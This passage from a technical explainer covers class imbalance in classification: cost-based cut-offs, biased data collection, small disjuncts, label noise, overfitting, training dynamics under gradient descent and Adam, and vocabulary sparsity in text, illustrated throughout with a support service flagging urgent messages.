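Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of this rule that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. If C is 1, the cut-off is 0.5, the same as when maximizing accuracy. If C is 9, it is 0.1, and if C is 99, it is 0.01.

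The rule is to flag a message when its log-odds exceed −log C, where C is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. Rarity lowers every message's log-odds by the logarithm of the imbalance ratio, and treating misses as worse than false alarms lowers the cut-off by log C. The two effects cancel when C equals the imbalance ratio. In the example at 1% prevalence, a score cut-off of zero is therefore best for a service that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

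The probability cut-off that maximises balanced accuracy equals the rare class's prevalence. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found this pattern in TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. As the researchers varied the prevalence between 5% and 50%, the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy moved with it.

A service with a lower C should not lower the cut-off that far. If C is 9, the best score cut-off is 1.20, which finds 42 of the 100 urgent messages and raises 138 false alarms. With each miss counted as nine false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to about 660 false alarms, compared with about 820 at the most accurate cut-off and 900 if the service never flags anything. Lowering the cut-off to zero would restore recall to 84% but raise the total to about 1,710, which is worse than having no classifier.

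C can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is honest. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15% and a $1,000 payment above 4%, so it can make sense to refuse a large payment that is probably honest.

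Costs must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan applications. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and a cost of 1, the lost profit, to refusing someone who would have repaid. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Suppose the bank lends to one applicant who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one of each. It loses 4 units, while four repaid loans would gain it 4. The difference is 8, but the table's costs give a difference of 6. The cut-off is still the same here, because it depends only on how much worse each wrong decision is than the right one. C should likewise be the difference in cost between missing an urgent message and catching it.

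### The case that imbalance is not the problem

Some researchers go further and argue that imbalance is not a problem in itself, and that classifiers miss rare classes because someone has left the cut-off at 0.5 or hasn't specified how serious each kind of error is. Provost, who co-wrote the study of 26 datasets described earlier, made this case in a 2000 workshop paper, *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*. Most learning algorithms assume that the goal is accuracy and that the classes will be as common in use as they were in the training data. Provost observed that both assumptions take effect largely through the cut-off, which anyone can change after training. Many studies had claimed to solve the problem by rebalancing the training data, but most had not checked whether a better cut-off would have been enough.

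Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, made that check for logistic regression. They simulated patients with a disease prevalence of 1% and trained models on 2,500 or 5,000 of them. With a cut-off of 0.5, median recall was 0%. Setting the cut-off at the prevalence balanced recall and false alarms much better, about as well as resampling the training data did. They also trained models on women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. With a cut-off of 0.5, logistic regression detected 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set. Recall rose to around 70% with either resampling or a cut-off of 0.192, the prevalence in the training data. The ROC area stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, so the models ranked the patients equally well in each case.

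A text classifier used for counting shows the same effect. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) tested software that detects mentions of human values. With a cut-off of 0.5, the main system found 39% fewer mentions than the reference labels contained. Cut-offs chosen to match the prevalence of each value brought the total to within 1% of the reference total.

In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) ran the broadest test, training four kinds of classifier on 45 tasks and choosing each cut-off on data kept apart from both training and testing. Compared with a cut-off of 0.5, the chosen cut-offs raised F1 for 138 of the 180 pairs of task and classifier and lowered it for 31, with an average gain of 0.059. Thirty of the tasks used artificial data, and the other fifteen came from only three sources, so the average may not hold for other tasks. Musayev also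 warns against relying on one dataset, because changing the cut-off made no difference to a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) on a popular set of card payments, yet random forests gained the most across the 45 tasks.

This evidence shows that a cut-off of 0.5 causes many of the misses blamed on imbalance, but rarity still matters when the cut-off is right. In the two-curve example with C fixed at 9, the best cut-off at 10% prevalence is zero and gives a recall of 84%. At 1% prevalence, the best cut-off gives a recall of only 42%. Even with exact probabilities and stated costs, the service then misses more than half of the urgent messages, because catching more of them would cost more in false alarms than it saves. Moving the cut-off would only change which errors the service makes, so to do better it needs stronger evidence, which it might get by asking customers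 an extra question.

### When rarity does not shift every case equally

The argument for moving the cut-off assumes that rarity lowers the log-odds of every case by the same amount. This assumption also lets us convert probabilities from one prevalence to another. Elkan proved that the conversion works if prevalence changes but the mix of cases within each class stays the same. A message with a probability of 88% in balanced data then has a probability of 7% at a prevalence of 1%, as in the table.

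Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, examine data in which the assumption fails. Small firms that go bankrupt may disappear from business records, while small firms that survive remain. Bankruptcy among small firms then looks rarer than it is, although the records for large firms may be accurate. Hosseininasab and Shugan call this localized minority imbalance. If π₁(x) is the chance that a minority case with features x enters the data, and π₀(x) is the same chance for a majority case, then:

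observed log-odds = true log-odds + log(π₁(x)/π₀(x))

If the ratio π₁(x)/π₀(x) is the same for every case, the last term is a constant, and moving the cut-off by that amount corrects for it. No single move works if the ratio varies with x.

Suppose half of the support service's messages arrive through a website and half through an app, and 1% are urgent in both. When an app user reports an emergency, staff usually phone back and delete the message, so nine in ten urgent app messages never reach the training data. A classifier that learns perfectly from these data will give every app message log-odds that are 2.3 too low. With the two curves from before and a cut-off that suits C = 99, it will find 84% of the urgent website messages but only 44% of the urgent app messages. Lowering the cut-off by 2.3 for both channels raises the share of urgent app messages found to 84%, but the classifier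 then flags 56% of the routine website messages.

An ordinary test would hide much of the damage, because test messages from the same archive also lack most of the app emergencies. Measured recall would be about 80%, when the true figure is 64%. Two separate cut-offs would solve the problem, but only if someone knew about the deletions. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that the deletions can't be detected from the data alone, because the archive looks the same whether app users rarely have emergencies or staff rarely keep the messages about them. Detecting the deletions takes outside information, such as the service's phone logs. For other settings, they suggest following up delayed outcomes, collecting targeted labels or auditing how the data were gathered.

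To measure the effect, Hosseininasab and Shugan took eight balanced datasets and deleted 95% of the minority examples from the training data, starting mostly with those that had low values of a randomly chosen feature. They left the test data intact. Averaged over five kinds of classifier, F1 fell from 95.2 out of 100 with the full training data to 33.6 after the deletions. Shifting all the log-odds by the same amount raised it to 48.9. Their own method, which reached 67.8, divides the majority examples by region, trains one classifier on each region together with all the minority examples, and combines the results.

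These scores show that standard corrections can fail badly on such data, but they don't prove that uneven deletion was the only reason. Hosseininasab and Shugan tuned the uniform shift on the damaged data, where nobody could have seen how large it needed to be. They also report that all the methods had similar ROC areas, which suggests that their method's advantage came more from better-placed cut-offs than from better ranking. A comparison with a single cut-off chosen on undamaged data would have helped to separate the two. When the researchers deleted minority examples at random, existing methods did slightly better than theirs. The deletions were simulated, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

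Uneven shifts can have other causes. In the study of human values, cut-offs that gave the right total for the whole collection gave totals for individual languages that were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%. Some languages may contain more mentions of values, or the classifier may be less accurate in some languages. Engineers can also create an uneven shift. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), correcting for prevalence repairs the probabilities after majority examples are removed at random, but not after SMOTE. SMOTE creates artificial minority examples by blending real ones, which also changes what the minority class looks like.

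### When the scores are wrong

The formula 1/(1 + C) gives the right cut-off only if the probabilities are accurate. Naive Bayes, an old and simple method for classifying text, treats each word as separate evidence and so tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan notes that it still usually ranks cases well, and recommends testing cut-offs on real data to find the best one. Stronger methods may need this too. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, show that for XGBoost on the German loan data, the cut-off with the lowest measured cost was far from the one the formula gives. The programming library scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the lowest-cost cut-off once the user supplies the costs.

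Searching for a better cut-off can raise F1 even when a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. Musayev found almost no relationship between a classifier's calibration error and its gain in F1 from a better cut-off (a correlation of −0.087). In the two-curve example, the probabilities are exact, but at 1% prevalence, lowering the probability cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raises F1 from 0.17 to 0.30.

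Searching for a cut-off requires examples of the rare class. In Musayev's tasks, the average gain in F1 was 0.120 at imbalance ratios between 15 and 40 but only 0.045 at ratios above 100. Musayev attributes the smaller gain to having too few minority cases in the data reserved for choosing the cut-off to place it reliably, though the study did not test this directly. If the support service reserves a quarter of its messages, the scores of a handful of the 25 urgent ones could decide where the cut-off goes.

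No cut-off can help if the classifier ranks the cases badly. Elkan describes an extreme example in C4.5, a program that builds decision trees and removes branches that don't seem to improve accuracy. When one class is very common, C4.5 often removes every branch. All cases then get the same score, so any cut-off flags either all of them or none.

Milder damage to the ranking lowers the ROC area. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe a 2019 comparison by Kovács on 104 imbalanced datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average ROC area of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Changing the cut-off could not have fixed the problem in those trees. Intharah and colleagues found no such gain in their own tests of two stronger methods, random forests and gradient boosting, where a well-chosen cut-off without resampling beat SMOTE on a measure that combines the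 recall of the two classes. The claim that imbalance is only a cut-off problem is therefore much closer to true for strong methods with plenty of data than for weak ones.

Provost accepted from the start that having too few examples is a separate problem from the cut-off, but experiments often confuse the two. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tested their taxonomy on genetic data by removing minority examples until the imbalance ratio reached 100. The recall of logistic regression fell from about 75–80% on balanced data to close to zero by a ratio of 20, which the researchers took as support for their theory of a moving boundary. But at a ratio of 100, where logistic regression found none of the minority cases, a training set of 400 has only about four minority examples, which may be too few to learn from wherever the cut-off is.

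## How rarity weakens learning

In the last section's two-curve example, the service knew exactly how often each score occurs among urgent and routine messages, so rarity only moved the best cut-off. A real classifier has to learn from labelled examples which features separate the classes. With few examples of one class, it does this badly, so the two curves overlap more than they need to, and changing the cut-off can't reduce that overlap.

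### What a hundred examples can teach

Suppose the word "smoke" occurs in 2% of urgent messages. A sample of 100 urgent messages will contain it twice on average, but 13% of samples won't contain it at all, and a classifier trained on one of those won't learn from it that the word is a sign of urgency. Another 5% of samples will contain it five times or more, which makes the word look at least two and a half times as common among urgent messages as it really is. An estimate based on the 9,900 routine messages has about a tenth of this random error, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

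These errors add up over many features. Text classifiers often use BERT, a language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. If d features vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the average of n examples lies about √(d/n) from the true centre of the class. With 768 features, the estimated centre would be off by about 0.3 for the routine messages and about 2.8 for the urgent ones. The true centres in the two-curve example were only 2 apart. Most of the error lies in directions unrelated to urgency, but a classifier can't distinguish those directions from the useful ones, so it gives them weight as well.

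### Small disjuncts

A rare class often contains different kinds of cases, and its few training examples have to cover all of them. Decision trees and rule-based programs split a class into pieces, each defined by a set of conditions. Researchers call these pieces disjuncts, and a small disjunct covers few training examples. In the support service, the 80 outage reports could form one or two large disjuncts, while the 3 reports of a device on fire would form a small one.

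Weiss uses a diagram to explain why small disjuncts are error-prone. The program has to draw a boundary around each subtype from the examples it has seen. The boundary around a common subtype fits closely, and about 10% of the area inside it belongs to the other class. A rare subtype has so few examples that about half of the area inside its boundary belongs to the other class, so the program will mislabel roughly half of the new cases that fall there.

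Real data show the same pattern. In one decision tree that Weiss examined, the disjuncts that correctly classified three training examples or fewer covered about half of all cases and produced 70% of the errors. Their error rate was about 2.3 times that of the larger disjuncts. Noise could explain part of that difference, but earlier experiments on artificial data ruled it out as the only cause. In those experiments, the researcher knew the true subtypes and all the labels were correct. The program learned the common subtypes perfectly but still made errors on the rare ones because the training set was too small.

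According to Weiss, rare classes contain a disproportionate share of rare subtypes, which connects the problems of rare classes and rare subtypes. Removing small disjuncts, the rules that each cover only a few training examples, doesn't solve these problems, because a program that deletes the branch for fires will miss every fire.

Testing may not reveal the problem. If the service sets aside a random quarter of its messages for testing, there is a 42% chance that all three fires end up in the training set, leaving none to test on. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) describes a similar case with images, where the labels are perfectly balanced but one class contains a rare visual variety that nobody has labelled.

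### One wrong label in a hundred

Suppose the staff who label the training messages wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 routine ones, or 99 messages, as urgent. Even if they label all 100 urgent messages correctly, about half of the 199 messages labelled "urgent" are routine. Mislabelling 1% of the urgent messages would put only one among the thousands labelled "routine", where it would make no noticeable difference.

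In the two-curve example, the messages labelled "urgent" would now have an average score of almost exactly 0, halfway between the true averages of the two classes.

With unlimited data, random mistakes like these would do little harm to the ranking. A message with a true probability p of being urgent would be labelled urgent with probability 0.01 + 0.99p. This rises with p, so the messages would stay in the same order and the service could adjust the cut-off. But the service has only 199 messages labelled urgent, and a flexible classifier may learn accidental features of the 99 false ones. Systematic mistakes are worse. If staff tend to mark angry messages as urgent, the classifier will learn to treat anger as a sign of urgency, and more data labelled the same way will reinforce this.

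Wrong labels in the test set also distort measured recall. A perfect classifier would find only the 100 truly urgent messages among the 199 labelled "urgent", for a measured recall of 50%. The classifier from earlier sections, with a true recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1.4%, would appear to have a recall of 31%. Rechecking the 199 "urgent" labels would remove nearly all of the damage in this example, and because the class is rare, this takes far less work than rechecking all 10,000 labels.

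### Scores that hold only in training

A classifier overfits when it does better on its training examples than on new ones. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explain why overfitting hurts the minority class more. They study classifiers that, like logistic regression, add up weighted features and a constant. The examples in their analysis form two round clouds of equal spread, one for each class.

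When each example has many features, a flat boundary can usually separate the classes in the training data, even if their underlying distributions overlap. The researchers concentrate on the support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Logistic regression reaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on data that a flat boundary can separate.

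The scores of new cases follow a normal curve for each class. The two curves overlap, so the classifier makes errors. The scores of the training cases follow the same curves with one difference. If κ is the margin and we count scores as positive on the correct side, then

training score = max(κ, score of a comparable new case)

Training raises every score that would have fallen short of the margin until it reaches the margin. The classifier gets all its training cases right, but only because it has fitted their accidental features. Training does not raise the score of a new case in this way, so that score can still fall short.

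The average squared push across all training cases can't exceed a limit that grows with the number of features per example. Lyu and colleagues describe this limit as a budget that the two classes share. Pushing a hundred minority scores a long way uses little of it, while pushing thousands of majority scores uses a lot. The margin is therefore widest when the boundary is close to the minority class and the minority training scores are pushed back across it. New minority cases then often fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

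Their main simulation used 10,000 training cases with 4,000 features, and 15% of the cases were in the minority class. Training pushed more than half of the minority scores to the margin. The theory also predicts error rates on new cases. The following figures come from solving its equations for this setting and for two other minority shares, with everything else unchanged.

| Minority share | Minority cases | Minority error | Majority error | Error in each class after resetting the cut-off |
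|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | under 0.01% | 22% |

The last column uses the cut-off that makes the two error rates equal. For comparison, a classifier with the ideal weights would have an error rate of 4% in each class, whatever the share.

The table separates the effect of the cut-off from the effect on learning. At a minority share of 15%, nearly all of the extra harm comes from the cut-off, since resetting it brings the error to 10%, close to the figure for balanced data. The remaining error above 4% is mostly due to the large number of features. At a minority share of 1%, resetting the cut-off still helps a lot, but both classes then have an error of 22%, more than twice the balanced figure. The weights are worse because the classifier had only 100 minority cases to learn them from. Lyu and colleagues prove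 that changing the margin between the classes alters only the constant in the score, not the direction of the weights. They also prove that the remaining error falls as the minority share, the number of examples per feature or the distance between the classes increases.

### When moving the cut-off is enough

Lyu and colleagues also ask what happens when the number of features becomes very large and the minority very rare. Let r be the number of features per minority example, and let S be the square of half the distance between the class centres, measured in standard deviations. Their result can then be put in terms of r and S:

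- If r is much smaller than S, the classifier makes almost no errors on either class, even without a correction.
- If r lies between S and S², the uncorrected classifier misses nearly the whole minority class, but a suitable cut-off removes nearly all the errors in both classes.
- If r is much larger than S², the average of the two error rates is about 50% or worse at any cut-off, which is no better than guessing.

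These conditions depend on the number of minority examples relative to the number of features and on how far apart the classes are, not on the imbalance ratio. The result describes a limit, so it doesn't give exact thresholds for a real dataset. But it explains how Provost could be right that many failures come only from the choice of cut-off, even though no cut-off fixes the others.

The theory assumes that data form round clouds of equal spread, which real texts don't, so the researchers also looked at real data. They took 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them negative, and used BERT to turn each review into 768 numbers. They then trained only the final layer of the classifier, a common way to adapt a language model to a new task. The training scores again looked like normal curves cut off at the margin, while the test scores looked like whole curves. The classifier was less accurate on new negative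 reviews than on new positive ones. The same pattern appeared in data on gene activity in blood cells and in photographs of dogs and deer. These results are good evidence for the distortion but weaker evidence for the theory's exact error rates, which depend on the artificial clouds.

Overfitting also makes the probabilities less reliable. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 500 features, Lyu and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were further from the observed frequencies when the minority was rarer, even after they had optimally reset the margin. The film reviews showed the same trend. The cut-off formula 1/(1 + C) depends on accurate probabilities, so it is less reliable for rarer classes.

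With more than two classes, the majority can damage a rare class's weights more directly. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) analyses classifiers with enough features to fit every training example. Training builds a separate list of weights for each class by adding the features of that class's examples and subtracting the features of the others. A rare class has far more examples to subtract than to add, so the accidental features of the subtracted examples come to outweigh what the rare class's examples have in common. Mor and Carmon found the same poor results on rare classes when they trained a more flexible classifier on standard image collections that they had made imbalanced.

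### Why training follows the majority

Rarity affects the course of training as well as its final result. If training stops early, the classifier may not have learned the rare class at all.

Nearly all neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. The program calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the average loss would change as each weight changes. It then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Each example contributes to the gradient, so if one class has 99 times as many examples as another, its total contribution starts out roughly 99 times as large.

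When logistic regression starts training on the 10,000 messages with every weight at zero, it gives each message a probability of 0.5 of being urgent. Each example pulls the constant b up or down with a force equal to the error in its probability. The 9,900 routine messages pull b down with a total force of 9,900 × 0.5 = 4,950, and the 100 urgent messages pull it up with a force of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The constant falls, which lowers the score of every message, including the urgent ones. If nothing else changed, b would stop at −4.6, where every message has a probability of 0.01 and the two forces balance, because 9,900 × 0.01 and 100 × 0.99 both equal 99.

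The value −4.6 is the logarithm of the prior odds from the last section, so the classifier first learns that urgent messages are rare. At that point, its recall at a cut-off of 0.5 is zero. The two classes influence the weights equally only once the majority's errors have become small, and the classifier can then make progress on what distinguishes them. In practice, it adjusts all its weights at once, so these stages overlap.

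Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, turn this into a precise condition. Let C here be the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, and let α be the angle between the two gradients. A sufficiently small step is certain to lower the minority's loss only if

1 + C × cos α > 0, or equivalently cos α > −1/C

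If the gradients are equally long, C is 1, and the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If C is 60, it holds only when the angle between them is less than about 91 degrees, so almost any conflict between the gradients makes the minority's loss rise while the average loss falls. For the constant b in the example, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and C starts at 99, so the condition is far from being met.

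Francazi and colleagues trained a small network to tell 30,000 pictures of animals from 500 pictures of vehicles, a ratio of 60 to 1. Within the first pass through the data, recall on the animals rose to 100% and recall on the vehicles fell to zero. They call this the minority initial drop. Overall recall on a balanced test set took about 2,200 steps to reach 70%. When they gave the two classes' gradients the same length before adding them, it took 122 steps. Nothing else about the task had changed, so the difference in gradient length accounts for most of the delay.

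To save time, training programs usually calculate each step from a small random batch of examples. A batch of 100 messages would contain one urgent message on average, and 37% of batches would contain none. A single urgent message also reveals little about what urgent messages have in common. Francazi and colleagues show that equalising the lengths of the gradients doesn't prevent the initial drop when training uses such batches, because the direction of the minority's gradient is also less reliable. The drop disappeared when they put equal numbers from each class in every batch.

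The imbalance ratio affects learning only through the ratio of the gradients. A class that is hard to learn can produce the same gradient disparity in balanced data, and in imbalanced data the disparity changes during training.

### How slowly a rare class is learned

Rarity slows learning even when the classes don't conflict. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Each class k has a single weight of its own, and its loss is half the square of that weight, so the best value is zero. The total loss counts each class in proportion to its share of the data, πₖ. A step of gradient descent with step size a therefore multiplies the weight by 1 − aπₖ, and after t steps the remaining error is

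(1 − aπₖ)ᵗ × the starting error

With a step size of 1, a class that makes up 99% of the data loses 99% of its error in one step. A class that makes up 1% loses only 1% of its error in the first step, still has 37% left after 100 steps, and takes 459 steps to lose 99%. A class that makes up 0.01% takes about 46,000 steps. A larger step size would help the rare classes, but a step size much above 1 would make the common class's weight swing back and forth.

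In this model, no class can push another's weight the wrong way, so the model explains slow learning but not the initial drop in recall. It also suggests that slow learning can be solved by making the size of each step independent of the size of the gradient. If the program uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount, the share πₖ no longer affects the speed of learning. Adam, the standard method for training language models, does something similar by dividing each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

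Kunstner and colleagues tested the idea on GPT2-Small, an early language model, which they trained to predict the next word in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each word is a class, and thousands of them are rare. They sorted the words by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the text. Ordinary gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of rare words, while Adam made progress on all of them. Rare words together make up so much of the text that learning them slowly keeps the average loss high, whereas slow learning on a 1% minority in a two-class task barely affects it.

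To check that the cause was class frequencies and not something peculiar to language, the researchers altered a well-known collection of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying digits and drawing a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, but Adam again learned both halves. The researchers calculated each step from all the data, so small batches can't have caused gradient descent's poor results.

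This result has two limits. The experiments measured loss on the training data, so they show how quickly a model fits rare classes, not how well it recognises new examples of them. Imbalance alone is also not enough to slow gradient descent. When examples share almost no features, the model learns each one independently, and Kunstner and colleagues found that it then fits rare and common classes equally fast.

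When several classes are rare, a classifier may take longest to learn to tell them apart from one another. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports a small test with four digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. The network first learned to recognise the two common digits, then to separate the rare digits from the common ones, and late in training to tell the two rare digits apart. A service with separate labels for fires and stolen accounts could have the same difficulty if both are rare.

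### Close to the right answer, and hundreds of passes away

Training can appear finished before the model has learned from a minority of the examples. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the loss into a majority part and a much smaller minority part. They prove that, under certain conditions, wherever training on all the data settles, there is a nearby model that has learned from the majority alone. They call this nearby model a stereotypical predictor. The minority need not have its own label, so the same mathematics applies to a rare class, a hidden subtype or a group of people.

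The theorem's two resting points are close together, but training can take a long time to move from one to the other. In one experiment on photographs, about 3% of the examples belonged to the minority. The researchers first trained a network on the majority alone until it settled, then continued on all the data. The weights had to move by only 0.6% of their total size, but this took an average of 469 passes through the data over 30 runs. Bachoc and colleagues note that a standard training run is a few hundred passes. Progress is slow because the majority's gradient is close to zero near the stereotypical predictor and the minority's is small, so each step is tiny.

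The experiment deliberately started from the stereotypical predictor, so 469 passes isn't an estimate of the delay in ordinary training. But the experiment does show that a nearly flat loss is poor evidence that the model has learned the minority.

### Thirty datasets

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked networks throughout training with Adam on 30 two-class datasets, with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129. Within three passes through the data, the networks correctly classified at least 99% of the majority training examples. On most of the datasets, recall on the minority training examples first fell to zero, then climbed to 100%. On test data, minority recall stayed lower than majority accuracy, and the gap tended to be wider at higher imbalance ratios.

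Adam helps a model fit rare words, but it didn't prevent the initial drop on these datasets. The networks fit the minority training examples perfectly, but Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly memorised these examples rather than learning what the class has in common.

One exception is a dataset on types of attack against computer networks, which has an imbalance ratio of 110 according to the study's text and 100 according to its table. The neural network learned both classes at the same rate, with no initial drop, and also did well on both in the test. This is probably because the classes hardly overlap. The dataset scored 0.91, the highest of the 30, on the silhouette coefficient, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1. But it has only about 22 minority cases, and a test set with a fifth of the data would contain just four or five of them, so the good test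 result is less certain than the pattern during training.

The number of minority examples mattered too. A protein dataset has a ratio of 111 and less clearly separated classes, but it has more than 1,290 minority cases. The network learned them more slowly than the majority, but without an initial drop in recall. Two other datasets are more closely matched, with nearly the same separation and ratios of around 40. Recall collapsed at the start on the one with 7 minority cases, of a bacterial protein, but not on the one with about 260, from mammograms. Two datasets can't prove the point, since they differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the view that having few minority examples does harm that the ratio doesn't capture.

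### What longer training can and can't repair

The initial drop and the slow start usually fade with more training. As the model learns the majority class, its errors on that class shrink, so the minority's examples have more influence over each step. Francazi and colleagues expect this to take longer as the imbalance ratio grows. A team that stops training when overall accuracy levels off may therefore stop far too soon. In the study of 30 datasets, accuracy on the majority was almost perfect after three passes, but most of the networks had yet to learn the minority.

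A model too simple to fit every example may never recover fully. Its training ends when the two classes' pulls cancel out. Because the minority has far fewer examples, its pull can match the majority's only if its error per example is still much larger. The logistic regression with only a constant ends training with an error of 0.99 on each urgent message and 0.01 on each routine one, however long it runs. This may partly explain why the network trained on animals and vehicles reached an overall recall of only 73% after 3,500 steps, compared with 88% when the classes had equal pull, though the run may also have been too short.

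Longer training doesn't remove overfitting. When a flat boundary can separate the data, gradient descent gradually approaches the widest-margin boundary that Lyu and colleagues analyse, so extra steps bring the classifier closer to the distorted scores. If there are only three examples of a fire, more training can't supply a fourth. And if half of the urgent labels are false, training for longer gives a flexible model more opportunity to memorise the false ones.

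The support service can tell which problem it has by comparing how well the classifier ranks urgent messages in the training data with how well it ranks new ones. If the ranking is poor in both, the service probably needs to train the classifier for longer or use a more flexible model. If the ranking is nearly perfect in training but much worse on new messages, the service needs more examples of urgent messages or a way of representing messages that requires fewer examples.

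## What is particular to text

A small class of texts is harder to learn than a small class of measurements because people can report the same emergency in many different words. A hospital that records blood pressure gets the same kind of number from every patient, including those with a rare disease, whereas a support service keeps receiving words it has never seen before. The fewer urgent messages the service has collected, the more of the words people use to report emergencies are missing from its data.

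### New messages bring new words

Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows with the amount of text. If a collection contains A words in total, the number of different words in it is roughly

T = kA^θ

where k and θ are constants that depend on the language and the kind of text, and θ is between 0 and 1. Avela and Ilmonen (2025), in *Extrapolated Markov Chain Oversampling Method for Imbalanced Text Classification*, fitted the law to Reuters news data and found a k of about 63 and a θ of about 0.378. With that θ, doubling the text adds about 30% more words. If messages to the support service followed the same law, the routine class, with 99 times as much text, would have about 5.7 times as many different words as the urgent class.

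Most of the words missing from a small class are ordinary words that also appear in other classes. When Avela and Ilmonen expanded their sample from half of the Reuters headlines about trade to all of them, 211 new words appeared. Of these, 156 already occurred in a half-sized sample of headlines on other subjects. In the half-sized data, those 156 words appeared only outside the trade class, so a classifier trained on it could easily have learned to count them as evidence that a headline was not about trade.

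### An emergency in unfamiliar words

Naive Bayes shows the effect clearly because it is little more than counting. It starts with the prior odds and multiplies them by one ratio for each word in the message, namely how common the word is in urgent messages divided by how common it is in routine ones. A word that never occurred in the urgent examples would make the whole product zero, so programs usually add one to every count:

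estimated frequency = (count in the class + 1) / (all words in the class + size of the vocabulary)

Suppose each message has ten words after the program discards the very common ones, and the vocabulary has 1,000 words. The urgent class then has 1,000 words of text and the routine class has 99,000, so the denominators are 2,000 and 100,000.

| Word | Count in urgent messages | Count in routine messages | Ratio |
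|---|---|---|---|
| charger | 3 | 199 | 1 |
| smoke | 9 | 9 | 50 |
| burning | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| melted | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| carpet | 0 | 49 | 1 |
| scorched | 0 | 0 | ignored |

A message saying that a charger is burning and there is smoke gets odds of 1/99 × 50 × 50, or about 25 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If another customer writes that a charger melted and scorched the carpet, the odds are only 1/99 × 2, a probability of 2%, so the message looks ordinary.

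The second message contains strong evidence of urgency, but that evidence is missing from the training data. Suppose that "melted" and "scorched" each make up one in a thousand words of urgent messages in the long run, and that "scorched" makes up one in 200,000 words of routine ones. Suppose also that the count for "melted" in the routine training messages matches its long-run frequency. With the true frequencies, the ratios would be about 4 and 200, and the message would have an 89% chance of being urgent. But a word that makes up one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words.

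Adding one to every count distorts the ratios when the classes differ so much in size. It cuts the ratio for "smoke" from 99 to 50. It also gives a ratio of 25 to a misspelt product name that occurs once in the routine messages and never in the urgent ones, so the name counts as evidence of an emergency. The classifier can therefore miss real emergencies and also raise false alarms over odd words.

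Newer classifiers start from word representations that are learned from huge amounts of unlabelled text and place "scorched" close to "burning". This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Avela and Ilmonen trained a neural network on Reuters headlines with a million ready-made word representations. In categories with less than 1.5% of the training headlines, it found only 21% of the members, compared with 60% in somewhat larger categories. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on recognising names in text in which language models needed at least 25 examples of a class to predict it at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy.

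### Overlapping labels and disagreeing readers

Many text labels overlap. Grief resembles sadness, and two patent categories may describe nearly the same concepts. If a text fits a common label and a rare one equally well, a classifier will favour the common one because its prior probability is higher. Henning and colleagues also point to catch-all classes such as "other", which contain everything the remaining labels leave out. Such a class is often the largest and the most varied, so almost any unusual text resembles something in it.

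When a text can have several labels, duplicating examples of a rare label can also add examples of a common one. If a message is labeled both "urgent" and "billing", duplicating it to get more urgent examples also adds billing examples, and billing may already be the most common label.

People who label text also disagree about where one label ends and another begins, and a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement about a rare class. Suppose two staff members independently label the 10,000 messages, and each marks 80 of the 100 urgent ones and 50 of the 9,900 routine ones as urgent. They agree on 98.7% of the messages, but of the 130 that one marks as urgent, the other marks only about 64 as urgent. Agreement, like error, should therefore be calculated separately for each class.

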